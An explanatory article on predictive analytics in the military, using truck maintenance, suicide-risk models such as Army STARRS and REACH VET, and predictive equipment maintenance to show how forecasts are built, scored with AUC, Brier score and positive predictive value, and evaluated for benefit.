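# Predictive Analytics in the Armed Forces: Reliability and Accountability

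## What changes when a military moves from describing the past to predicting the future?

Predictive analytics uses past data to estimate events or quantities that have not yet been observed. Insurers and weather services have done this for decades. Armed forces now use it to predict vehicle and aircraft maintenance, fuel and ammunition supply, personnel matters and enemy behaviour. Much of the data is of a kind that armies have long collected, such as truck counts and attack logs. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in recorded cases and applies them to new ones, is more recent, as are data platforms large enough to combine a whole military's records. Most of the public evidence is American because the United States publishes more about its systems than other countries do.

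Military staffs usually place prediction in a scheme of four kinds of analytics. A single fleet of trucks is enough to show them all.

### Four questions about one truck fleet

Suppose a transport battalion owns 200 trucks, and a clerk counts from the maintenance log that 24 are out of service today. This is descriptive analytics, a summary of recorded data on what has happened or how things stand.

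Diagnostic analytics tries to find out why something happened, such as why 24 trucks in a battalion are down. Eleven of the 24 have broken water pumps, and nine of those eleven spent last month on the same desert exercise. Dust is the most obvious explanation, but age would explain the broken pumps just as well if the battalion sent its oldest trucks to the desert. Establishing the cause takes more evidence than counting the broken trucks.

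Nobody can look up which of the 176 working trucks will fail within 30 days. Predictive analytics estimates each truck's probability of failure, perhaps 40% for one and 3% for another, based on what happened to similar trucks in the past.

Prescriptive analytics uses predictions and stated goals to recommend an action, such as repairing one vehicle before another. Suppose a cargo truck has a 40% chance of failing, and the battalion's only recovery vehicle, which tows the others home, has a 25% chance. If the commander regards losing the recovery vehicle as three times as bad, the expected losses are 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 for the cargo truck and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for the recovery vehicle, so the recovery vehicle should be repaired first. The factor of three is the commander's judgment and could not be derived from data on mechanical failures.

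The analytics vision of Canada's defence department lists four general questions: what happened, why did it happen, what will happen, and what should we do? It places them on a curve, adapted from the research firm Gartner, along which both value and difficulty rise. According to Potomac Officers Club's *US Army Joint Munitions Command Debuts Data Analytics Framework*, the command sorts its work in the same way and chooses a method based on the issue, the time available and the action it wants to take.

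An organisation needs description before it can predict, but it can skip diagnosis, even though the curve suggests that it must go through every stage in order. A model can predict pump failures quite well from mileage and past postings while nobody knows what breaks the pumps. Description is necessary because the predictions are based entirely on the records.

### From past records to a repair order

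Robert Grossman, who directs a data science centre at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, describe the general process in *From Data to Victory* (2026). Developers collect data, use them to train a model, run the model on new inputs and build it into a system that acts on the output. Someone then measures the effect. For the trucks, each step involves a choice that a commander reading the final list will probably never see.

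The past records might cover two years, with one row per truck per month giving its mileage, age, date of last service and type of terrain. *Sustainment Proactivity*, a U.S. Army proposal for predicting convoy breakdowns, uses much the same kinds of variables: vehicle condition, operating environment and maintenance history.

Next, somebody has to define the outcome. "Failure" could mean any logged fault or only a fault that stops the truck, and the two definitions lead to different models. Under either definition, the model learns about the trucks only through the logbook. If a crew fixes a breakdown at the roadside without logging it, that truck counts as healthy.

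A prediction of failure also needs a time horizon, here 30 days, because every truck fails eventually. The probability rises with the length of the horizon. If a truck's risk of failure is 12% a month and stays constant, its risk over 90 days is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%. A planner who compares a 30-day figure for one fleet with a 90-day figure for another can therefore misjudge which is in worse shape. The horizon must also leave enough time to act. A seven-day warning comes too late if a new pump takes three weeks to arrive.

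Then comes training. Decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision which a person formally takes, have existed since the 1970s, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, point out. Early versions relied on intricate decision trees that developers built by hand. An expert might have written a rule such as "inspect any truck that has gone 10,000 km since its last service". In machine learning, a program instead adjusts the weight of each variable until its estimates fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. One of the simplest methods, logistic regression, uses this formula:

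p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here p is the estimated chance of failure, the x's are facts about the truck (mileage, age and so on) and the b's are weights that the program calculates from past cases. The formula converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. Larger models have far more weights and more complicated formulas, but developers also fit them to past cases.

When mechanics enter current data about a truck, the model returns a number called a score. A score may be a probability or only a ranking, so a score of 0.4 does not necessarily mean a 40% chance.

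To act on a model's scores, a battalion needs a threshold, the level at which a score triggers an action such as sending a truck to the workshop. Suppose an inspection takes 6 hours of mechanics' time and a roadside breakdown is as bad as losing 40. If inspection reliably finds and cures the fault, and the scores are true probabilities, a truck is worth inspecting whenever its probability of breaking down exceeds 6/40, or 15%. In wartime, when a stranded truck may lead to deaths, the same reasoning gives a much lower threshold, and the workshop fills up with trucks that would have been fine. Two battalions with identical software can therefore behave quite differently because their commanders are worried about different mistakes.

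The last step is to measure the result after 30 days. This is difficult when mechanics have already repaired a truck, because no one can directly observe whether it would have failed without the repair.

Grossman and Goldman trace the same chain in a small attack drone that steers itself onto a target, such as a tank, after its operator has marked it. In each new video frame, the model scores patches of pixels by how likely they are to be the marked object. The drone's software uses the scores to pick a position and steers towards it, and success is measured by whether the drone hits the target. The chain from prediction to result takes seconds, compared with a month for the trucks. They also list common reasons why such projects fail, few of which concern the mathematics: poor or insufficient data, data that are available when the model is trained but not when it is used, models that never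 leave the laboratory, and users without enough training.

### Forecasts and classifications of a present fact

"Predictive" has a broader meaning in machine learning than in ordinary speech. Grossman and Goldman apply it to a model that scores the likelihood that a computer network user is an insider threat. They also apply it to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Both uses are correct, because in the technical sense a model predicts whenever it estimates something unknown from something known, even if the unknown thing is in the present or the past.

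The difference between a forecast and a classification of a present fact matters to anyone who has to rely on a model's output. A forecast predicts a future event, with a stated time horizon and ideally a probability. A classification estimates something already true but unknown, such as whether an image shows a jeep, a truck, a tank or no vehicle at all. A scout can check that classification the same day by walking to the field, but a forecast that a truck will break down within 30 days can't be checked until the truck breaks down or the 30 days pass.

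A classification may also be hard to check, because nobody can reach the field or a strike has destroyed the evidence. But the answer already exists when the model makes its estimate, so testers can assemble thousands of images with known contents and test the model before anyone uses it. Testers of a forecasting model can use old cases by hiding the later part of the record. They then have to assume that next month will resemble the months in the archive, which nobody can verify until next month is over.

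Some systems, such as those that score insider threats, produce output that could be either a classification or a forecast. A score of 0.7 could mean that a user is already passing files to a foreign service, which investigators could confirm now. The same score could instead mean that the user is the sort of person who might do so in the next year, but has so far done nothing. A security officer who cannot tell which meaning applies has no sound basis for choosing between arresting the user and talking to them.

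Wood and colleagues argue more broadly that the term "military AI" covers so many types of system that a criticism of one often does not apply to another, so people should say exactly which system they mean. Praise should be just as specific. A high accuracy figure for recognising vehicles in drone video is not evidence that anyone can predict where the vehicles will be next week.

### A different kind of claim

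A descriptive report on a unit's trucks can be wrong in two ways. The clerk may miscount the entries in the log, or the log may not match the trucks. Somebody could find either error today by checking the report against the log and the log against the motor pool.

The Pentagon has had this problem on a large scale with Advana, its central data and analytics platform. According to MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues*, the department's Inspector General found that the office running Advana had only "limited assurance" that the data arriving from other systems were accurate and complete. The office had connected 78 of 387 source systems without first making data-sharing agreements, and it had no checks in place to confirm that incoming data were sound. Officials there said they had not believed the relevant federal standards applied to every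 source system, and the office rejected ten of the auditors' twelve recommendations. The audit does not show how many figures in Advana were wrong, but any forecast based on them is uncertain because the office could not be confident that they were right.

Unlike a description of the past, a forecast can disappoint without anyone having made an error. Suppose a model gives a truck an 8% chance of failing within 30 days, the battalion sends it out, and it breaks down on day 12. The records may have been correct, the model well made and the decision sensible, because events with an 8% chance happen about once in every twelve or thirteen tries. A bad forecast can also turn out right, as when an officer swears that a worn-out truck is certain to get through and it does.

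So a single outcome is very weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, unless the forecaster claimed certainty. A group of outcomes is stronger evidence. If 50 trucks each have an 8% risk of breaking down and fail independently of one another, about four should break down. Two or six breakdowns would be unremarkable, but fifteen would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low. Zero would also be suspicious, since it has only about a 1.5% chance of happening. A battalion with a large fleet can collect such evidence within months, while a headquarters that forecasts whether a particular neighbour will invade this spring gets only one outcome.

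A commander can ask the staff whether a report is true, but no one can answer that question about a forecast yet. The commander has to ask instead what the forecast is based on, how accurate similar forecasts have been, and what the unit will do if the less likely outcome happens.

### How far the shift has gone

The US military was already trying to predict the course of battles in the late 2000s, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded Deep Green. The programme was meant to simulate many possible courses of a battle and keep re-estimating which one the real battle was following. Most current efforts start with more modest problems in supply and maintenance.

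The U.S. Army states in its enterprise analytics strategy that it must move from descriptive and diagnostic analytics towards predictive and prescriptive ones. Lieutenant General Heidi Hoyle, then the Army's senior logistics staff officer, described the aim as anticipating needs rather than reacting to them. In *Predictive Logistics*, Hoyle (2025) writes of sensors that warn of a fault before it occurs and algorithms that forecast demand, but she is describing the battlefield of 2040. The benefits she says are already visible come from sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing. The U.S. Army's *Predictive Logistics in Data-Driven Sustainment* reports that dozens of analytics tools were under development. The Department of the Air Force (2026) lists better predictive maintenance among the goals of its AI strategy, with an implementation plan to follow.

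Grajales (2025), in *The Predictive Turn*, writes as the officer in charge of support operations for a logistics battalion, and he recommends tools that fit in a spreadsheet: trend lines, moving averages and simple regression. In one of his cases, staff tracked vehicles for 60 days and noticed that forklifts sent to motor pools often stopped working the next day. The cause was mislabelled loads that were too heavy for the forklifts' hydraulics. In another, fuel use in an exercise jumped on two days out of five because armoured units had joined the force and light infantry had left it. Both findings are useful, but they explain past events rather than predict future ones. His closest example of forecasting is a brigade that used open-source AI to track hurricanes and staged supplies in two regions in advance, but he does not report how well the choice of regions matched the storms. He also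 warns that platoons, companies and battalions often struggle to collect and combine data, which limits the accuracy of any model. On this evidence, ordinary units had barely begun to use prediction in early 2025.

Across the department, the main change has been to the underlying data. Advana draws on more than 400 business systems, according to *Analytic Tools*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (since renamed the Super Intelligence Office; ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). Pulse, one of the office's best-known products, describes how the department is performing so that senior leaders can monitor it. In January 2026, the month of the Pentagon's new AI strategy, the Deputy Secretary ordered three teams to divide the work on Advana. Under the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and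 Enhance Auditability* (2026), one team expands Advana's core data layer into a War Data Platform, on which the department can build AI applications. Another runs a version for financial management, and the third sorts out the remaining applications. By July, the War Data Platform was working with more than 55 organisations and over 700 data sources, according to the Department of War (2026), which had just hired Accenture Federal Services to integrate it.

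The platform's most urgent public task nevertheless concerns the past. After eight failed attempts, the Pentagon wants a clean financial audit for fiscal year 2028, and Vincent (2026), in *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*, reports that officials have built the plan around the new platform. They could not modernise all the old systems within two years, so they identified 70 critical systems that hold most of the financial data and set up regular feeds from them. They also intend to use AI inside the platform to reconcile transactions and spot faulty sources. In November 2026 the comptroller announced that about 56% of the department's assets had clean opinions, the first time a majority had done so. The department still has much work to do to describe its past finances accurately, and its forecasts of spending and stocks will be no better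 than the accounts they are based on.

The Maven Smart System began in intelligence work and has moved toward prediction. It grew out of Project Maven, an effort begun in 2017 to label drone imagery, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story. The software company Palantir turned it into a command-and-control platform that combines satellite, drone, radar and other data and picks out possible targets. Most of this is classifying what is already there, such as identifying a shape as a vehicle or a building as a weapons store. One component, described in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, proposes which weapon to assign to which target, which makes it prescriptive analytics. Maven can therefore go from classification to recommendation with little forecasting in between.

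Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the start of the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, the Deputy Secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding.

The platform is now spreading into force readiness, supply chains and budgeting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, the war had exposed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. This requires forecasting, since the stocks in 90 days depend on how much the forces fire and how much the factories deliver. Harper quotes Stanley as saying that the department is "really good" at tactical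 uses, but he said it is not good at connecting logistics and procurement data well enough to know what to do today for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days.

Outside the United States, the public record is thinner. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In a published statement of aims, Canada's defence department and armed forces (DND/CAF) promise trusted decision support in near real time anywhere in the world. They class descriptive and basic diagnostic work as "self-serve" analytics and reserve prediction and prescription for an advanced category. If this division holds in practice, officers will be able to count broken trucks themselves but will need specialists to predict which trucks are likely to break next.

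## How can anyone tell whether a prediction is any good?

A battalion that receives a 30-day failure probability for each truck can check the forecasts for discrimination and calibration once the 30 days are over. A model discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the trucks that break down than to those that keep running. It is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the trucks with a 30% forecast break down.

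A model can be well calibrated but bad at ranking trucks by risk, or the reverse. If 12% of a fleet breaks down every month, a clerk who writes "12%" beside every truck has perfect calibration, but the list doesn't help a workshop decide which truck to inspect first. If a model's good forecasts were all halved, the trucks would stay in the same order and the workshop could still use the list to set priorities. But a supply officer who added up the halved probabilities to order spare pumps would order half as many as the battalion needs.

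### Five forecasts scored by hand

Suppose a model makes forecasts for five trucks, and trucks A and C break down.

| Truck | Forecast | Broke down (1) or not (0) | Squared difference | Squared difference if every forecast were 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
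| Mean | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Analysts can measure discrimination by pairing each truck that broke down with each truck that did not. In five of the six pairs, the truck that broke down had the higher forecast. The exception is C, which broke down but had a lower forecast than B, which did not. The share of pairs ranked correctly, here 0.83, is called the area under the curve, or AUC. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

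The forecasts look well calibrated here, since they add up to 2.0 and two trucks broke down. But five trucks are too few to show more than that the forecasts were right on average. A proper check needs hundreds of forecasts. It sorts them into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares the average forecast in each band with the share of trucks in that band that failed.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

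Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is each probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The five squared differences add up to 0.70, so the score is 0.14. Halving every forecast leaves the AUC at 0.83 but worsens the Brier score to 0.215. Because the differences are squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A 90% forecast for a truck that does not fail adds 0.81 to the sum, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The score also favors honest forecasts, because if a truck's true chance of failure is q, the expected score for a forecast p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

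A Brier score means little by itself. The last column of the table gives the result for a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of failure for every truck. That forecaster scores 0.24, and the model's error is about 42% lower. The comparison still gives the forecaster an unfair advantage, because no one could have known in advance that 40% of the trucks would fail. A fair baseline would use last year's failure rate.

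### When the event is rare

Many of the events that armed forces most want to predict are far rarer than truck breakdowns. If 100 out of 100,000 people will have some event in the coming year, the base rate, or the share of the whole population that has the event, is 0.1%. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of the people who will have the event and wrongly flags 5% of those who won't.

| | Event occurs | No event | Total |
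|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the event really occurs. Here it is 80 out of 5,075, or 1.6%, so there are about 62 false alarms for every true case. With s for the share of events caught, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate, the general formula is:

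Positive predictive value = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The share of a model's flags that are correct, called its positive predictive value, depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the event is. If 10% of people were going to have the event, a model that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would have a positive predictive value of 64%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same model would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, some sixty times lower, for even half its flags to be correct.

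Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, is misleading here. The model is right about 94,985 people, or 95%, while someone who predicts "never" for everyone is right 99.9% of the time but identifies no one. The Brier score has a similar weakness, because a constant forecast of zero scores 0.001, which looks excellent unless it is compared with another forecast's score.

Still, the model does separate people at higher risk from those at lower risk. Those it flagged have 16 times the average risk, and those it did not flag have a risk of about 1 in 4,700. Whether that is useful depends on what happens to the 5,075 people it flagged.

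### A fair test

A model with enough weights can fit chance patterns in its training records, so a fair test trains it on records up to a certain date, fixes the threshold, and then tests it only on later records. If a developer instead shuffles two years of truck records and sets aside a random fifth for testing, the training set will include records from after many of the test records. A model trained on August's pump failures may then do well at "forecasting" July's, but a battalion using the model won't have records from the future. This is a form of data leakage, in which information unavailable at the time of prediction inflates the results.

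The test also needs to compare the model with a simple alternative, such as inspecting the oldest trucks first. *Predicting suicides among US Army soldiers after leaving active service* (2024) compared a lasso, a regression that shrinks its weights and drops variables that add little, with an ensemble, which combines many machine-learning models. The lasso discriminated as well as the ensemble over all but the shortest time horizons, and its calibration was mostly better. Its AUC on test data was 0.87 for suicides in the first month after leaving service and 0.72 over ten years. Without this comparison, the researchers could easily have credited the ensemble's complexity for results that a much simpler method could produce.

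### Soldiers leaving psychiatric hospital

Suicide prediction is a useful worked example because few military predictions have been studied as carefully, and death records show what happened to people whether or not a model flagged them.

The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers, or Army STARRS, is a research project on suicide among US soldiers. Kessler, Warner and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting suicides after psychiatric hospitalization in US Army soldiers*, used its data on 53,769 hospitalisations of active-duty soldiers between 2004 and 2009. They wanted to predict suicide in the 12 months after a soldier left hospital. A later review of the project, *The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS)*, reports that 68 soldiers died by suicide in that period after discharge. This was 12% of all Army suicides, and a rate of 263.9 per 100,000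 person-years compared with 18.5 for the Army as a whole. (One person followed for one year is a person-year.)

The 5% of hospitalisations with the highest predicted risk preceded 36 of these 68 suicides (52.9%). That 5% was about 2,690 of the 53,769 hospitalisations, so roughly 1.3% of the flagged stays were followed by a suicide within the year. The review gives a rate of 3,824.1 suicides per 100,000 person-years for this group, which is higher because follow-up averaged only about a third of a year per flagged stay. Follow-up was presumably this short because many soldiers left the Army or went back into hospital.

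The model distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk soldiers well for such a rare event, although with only 68 deaths, a few cases would change the percentages noticeably. The result shows only how well the model ranked soldiers by risk. They had left hospital years before the model existed, so nobody acted on their scores. Kessler and colleagues wrote that the concentration of risk might justify extra care for the highest-risk group, but that the decision also depended on what the care cost, how well it worked and whether it did harm.

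### REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which treats former service members, began using a predictive model nationally in 2017 through its REACH VET programme. Every month the model analyses the health records of patients who have had VA care in the previous two years and identifies the 0.1% at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator alerts each patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient, often to draw up a safety plan for a crisis.

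The first version used 381 variables, and Ronald Kessler of Harvard helped cut them to 61. He explained in Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that adding variables improves a model's accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy levels off and then falls.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction model*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied the 61-variable model to five months of data from 2018. In an average month, it flagged 6,276 of 6.28 million patients. Of the 179 patients who died by suicide in the following 30 days, 3.4 had been flagged.

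| | Army STARRS, after hospitalisation | REACH VET, original model |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 53,769 hospital stays, 2004–2009 | About 6.28 million patients a month, 2018 |
| Time horizon | 12 months | 30 days |
| Share flagged | 5% | 0.1% |
| Share of suicides captured | 52.9% | 1.9% |
| Positive predictive value | About 1.3% per stay | 0.054% |
| Outcomes after flagging | Nobody acted on the scores | Fewer documented attempts, no detected change in deaths |

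REACH VET draws on a population with a much lower base rate, looks only 30 days ahead and flags a share of patients one-fiftieth as large as the other model's, so the table does not show that its model is by far the worse one. Harris and colleagues point out that even perfect foresight would have given it a positive predictive value of only about 2.8%, because there were 179 deaths and nearly 6,300 places on the list. A longer horizon also raises the positive predictive value. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, counted 84 suicides within six months among 30,288 flagged patients, or 0.28%.

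Changing which outcome is counted makes a bigger difference. When Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths, 325 of the flagged patients had an event each month, a positive predictive value of 5.2%. The patients and their scores were the same, and the model had been built to predict only deaths. Patients it had not flagged still accounted for 85.5% of these events.

The 2018 figures are a test on later data, since VA had set the model's weights in 2017. When VA's scientists first developed the approach, the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the rate of patients overall. In the 2018 data, Harris and colleagues found that this group died by suicide at 19.3 times the rate of other patients. The model may not have got worse, because there were so few deaths that the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.0 to 31.3. Harris and colleagues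 also had to reconstruct the scores, and clinicians were already contacting flagged patients, which may have prevented some deaths.

An average over 6 million people can hide large differences between groups. Patients with recent involvement in the criminal justice system made up 0.8% of the population but 11.8% of the flagged group. The model flagged about 18% of those in this group who died by suicide, compared with 1.9% overall, mainly because it flagged a much larger share of them. Government Executive reports that an investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organisation, found that the model gave more weight to being a white man than to factors that mainly affect women.

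VA replaced the model in June 2025, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by McCarthy, one of the VA scientists behind the programme. The new version, REACH VET 2.0, adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, a summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a model with 650 predictors, developed on more than 7 million veterans observed between 2016 and 2019. The summary claims that the model identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups, but gives no figures. Those records are at least five years older than the model's first use, so the most useful figure would be its accuracy on patients in 2025 and 2026.

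### Whether flagging people helped them

Government Executive (2025) reported that VA told lawmakers REACH VET had identified over 130,000 veterans at elevated risk. Finding out whether being flagged helps patients requires comparing what happened to them with what would have happened otherwise. Neither the number of veterans flagged nor the model's accuracy is evidence of a benefit.

Comparing patients before and after the model flags them gives the wrong answer. Recent suicide attempts and hospital visits raise a patient's score, so the model tends to flag people when they are at their worst, and many would improve anyway. This effect is called regression to the mean. McCarthy and colleagues measured it by running the algorithm on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. The share of top-tier patients with a documented suicide attempt fell by 7 percentage points between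 the six months before identification and the six months after, although no one had contacted them because of a score.

Under REACH VET the equivalent fall was 10 points. To allow for other changes between the two periods, McCarthy and colleagues also tracked patients just below the cut-off, whose share fell by 3 points before the programme and 4 points during it. The programme's apparent effect is therefore (10 − 4) − (7 − 3), or 2 points. After adjusting for age and sex, they estimated a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented attempt. The adjustment more than doubles the estimate, which is a reason to be careful about its size, but both figures show a reduction. The true effect could also be larger, because clinicians who watch a patient closely may record attempts they would otherwise have missed. Flagged patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits and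 were more likely to get a new safety plan.

McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths within six months. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk of Suicide*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) extended the analysis to two years and to patients flagged up to June 2021, and again found no association with suicide or with death from any cause. The hazard ratio for suicide, where 1 means no effect and anything lower means fewer deaths, was 1.25 at 12 months (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 at 24 months (0.68 to 1.24).

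Those intervals are consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference in suicide risk over 12 months would require about 1.4 million patients, nearly six times as many as they had. Some of the flagged patients also never received the extra care. According to McCarthy, clinicians tried to contact only 43% of them in March 2017. That share rose to 86% by December 2018 and 99% by September 2021. The evidence supports a reduction in suicide attempts. It rules out a large reduction in deaths but can't show whether there was a small one.

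### Is a low positive predictive value fatal?

Many researchers think numbers like these make suicide prediction useless in practice. Matthew Spittal of the University of Melbourne and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and concluded that machine-learning algorithms are too inaccurate for screening people or deciding who should get priority for help (reported by the science news service Scimex, 2025). If more than 98 of every 100 flags are false alarms, staff spend nearly all their time on people who were never going to die by suicide, and most of those who will die are not on the list.

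Defenders of the models reply that a false alarm is only as bad as the action it triggers. In the example of 100,000 people, suppose that reaching one true case is worth 100 unnecessary phone calls. With 80 true cases and 4,995 false alarms, the model scores 80 − 4,995/100, or about 30. Calling nobody scores 0, and calling everybody scores 100 − 99,900/100, or −899. But if the action were compulsory admission to hospital, and one true case justified only 20 mistaken admissions, the same model, with the same positive predictive value of 1.6%, would score about −170, and it would be better to flag no one.

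Statisticians call this measure net benefit. *Predicting suicides among US Army soldiers after leaving active service* found that its model had a positive net benefit, compared with treating everyone or no one, over a range of plausible thresholds. The best model can also change with the threshold. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) compared a model for suicide by any method with one built for firearm suicide. The general model predicted firearm suicides better at the highest threshold, and the firearm-specific model predicted them better at lower thresholds.

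The reply is right that a low positive predictive value alone should not rule out a model. But net benefit counts every true case a model flags as a gain, which assumes that acting on the flag helps that person. For REACH VET, some evidence supports that assumption for suicide attempts, but none so far supports it for deaths.

REACH VET flags few of the patients who die by suicide, which is a harder problem than its false alarms. If clinicians had prevented every suicide among the patients flagged in those months of 2018, suicides in the following 30 days would have fallen by about 2%. Flagging more people would capture more deaths, but it would also add work and lower the positive predictive value further. Kessler would rather concentrate on recently hospitalised patients, using a different model. He told Government Executive that this would reach three times as many of those who die by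 suicide for the same money and effort. He was describing his own continuing research, and even if the program reached more people at risk, it would still need to show that the contact saves them.

A flag may also harm a serving soldier's military career, a risk that veterans do not face. *SAFEGUARD*, which describes an Army system for predicting suicide risk at key points in a military career, notes that fear of career repercussions often keeps service members from seeking help. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a confidential phone call from a clinician, but far more if a commander learns of the flag and takes the soldier off a deployment. Soldiers who hear about such cases may stop telling doctors the things that the model uses to predict risk.

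## How well does prediction work for equipment and supplies?

Breakdowns in vehicles, aircraft and ships are easier to forecast than almost anything else in the armed forces. A fleet contains hundreds of similar machines, so analysts can use what happened to one to predict what will happen to others. Worn parts also often heat up or vibrate before they break. And because breakdowns are far more frequent than suicides, analysts can check a model's forecasts within weeks.

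If prediction has clear benefits anywhere in the military, it should have them in equipment and supplies. American policy has favoured this use for more than twenty years, but most of the evidence still consists of savings that the armed services have calculated themselves.

### Three ways to maintain a tyre

*Military Readiness*, a 2022 review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses a tyre to explain three approaches to maintenance. A unit can drive on the tyre until it fails. This gets full use out of the tyre, but one that bursts at speed may wreck the suspension and injure the crew, perhaps far from any workshop. The unit can instead change every tyre after 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition, and throw away some good ones. Under predictive maintenance, the unit uses sensor readings and past failures to estimate when each tyre will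 wear out, and changes it shortly before then. One vehicle may need all three approaches, because some parts are too cheap, or their failure too harmless, to be worth predicting.

Replacing parts on a fixed schedule only helps if they become more likely to fail as they age. Suppose a circuit board has a 2% chance of failing every month, however old it is. A new board has the same chance, so replacing the old one doesn't reduce the risk. If a bearing's monthly risk climbs from 1% when new to 10% after five years, replacing it then lowers the risk by nine percentage points. But under a fixed schedule, all bearings are replaced at the same age, even if some spent those years in the desert and others in a hangar. A predictive model is meant to estimate the risk for each bearing separately.

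### From a sensor reading to a repair order

According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022), the Air Force used two kinds of model, one based on past flight, maintenance and supply records and the other on readings from sensors on the aircraft. Moving the data can be harder than collecting them. The Navy told GAO that it had gone from one sensor reading an hour to one a second, 3,600 times as many, while ships had limited bandwidth for sending them ashore. Army mechanics did not have enough of the portable computers they needed to get data off their vehicles.

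The model then estimates either the part's risk of failure within some period or its remaining life. Suppose a helicopter gearbox's vibration has risen from 2.0 to 2.6 units over the last 60 flight hours, and gearboxes of this type tend to fail soon after reaching 4.0. If vibration keeps rising by 0.01 an hour, the gearbox has about 140 hours left. A straight line is a crude model, since cracks often grow faster as they get longer. A better model would fit a curve to data from earlier gearboxes and give a range, such as 80 to 150 hours.

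When the risk passes a threshold, the software alerts the mechanics, who order a part and book time in the hangar. GAO found that the services could take anywhere from days to years to get a spare part, so a warning 140 flight hours ahead will not always be enough.

### The 10% rule

Suppose that replacing a part early costs $10,000, that a failure in service costs $100,000, and that replacement prevents the failure. Let p be the probability that the part fails before the next chance to replace it:

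Expected cost of waiting = p × $100,000

Cost of replacing now = $10,000

Replacement is cheaper when p is above 10,000/100,000, or 10%. As with truck inspections, the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the cost of the failure it prevents.

The rule can look wrong to the mechanics who follow it. If 100 parts each have a 15% chance of failing, replacing them all costs $1 million, while leaving them in place costs $1.5 million on average. Replacement is cheaper, but about 85 of the parts would have kept working. The rule also depends on calibrated probabilities. If a model gives an 8% risk for parts whose true risk is 16%, mechanics will leave in place parts that should be replaced.

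The rule leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Remaining life.** A part that survives will still need replacing one day. If it has a tenth of its life left, replacing it now wastes only about $1,000, and a failure costs $90,000 more than a planned replacement would have. The threshold then falls to about 1%.
- **Imperfect repairs.** If replacement prevents only 80% of failures, perhaps because mechanics sometimes install parts badly, the threshold rises to 12.5%.
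- **Scarce spares.** Two helicopters may have risks of 15% and 30% when the unit has one spare. If a third helicopter is already grounded for want of the same part, fitting the spare there puts an aircraft back in service today.
- **Crew safety.** If a failure could bring down the helicopter, and the Army values that loss at $20 million, the threshold falls to 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Few fleets have enough failures to show whether a forecast of 0.05% is accurate.

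When GAO visited Air Force units, officials had no extra parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135, a refuelling tanker, and parts shortages also limited it on the B-1 bomber. Prediction can make a shortage worse at first, because units request a new part before they can hand in the old one for overhaul.

### Twenty years of policy

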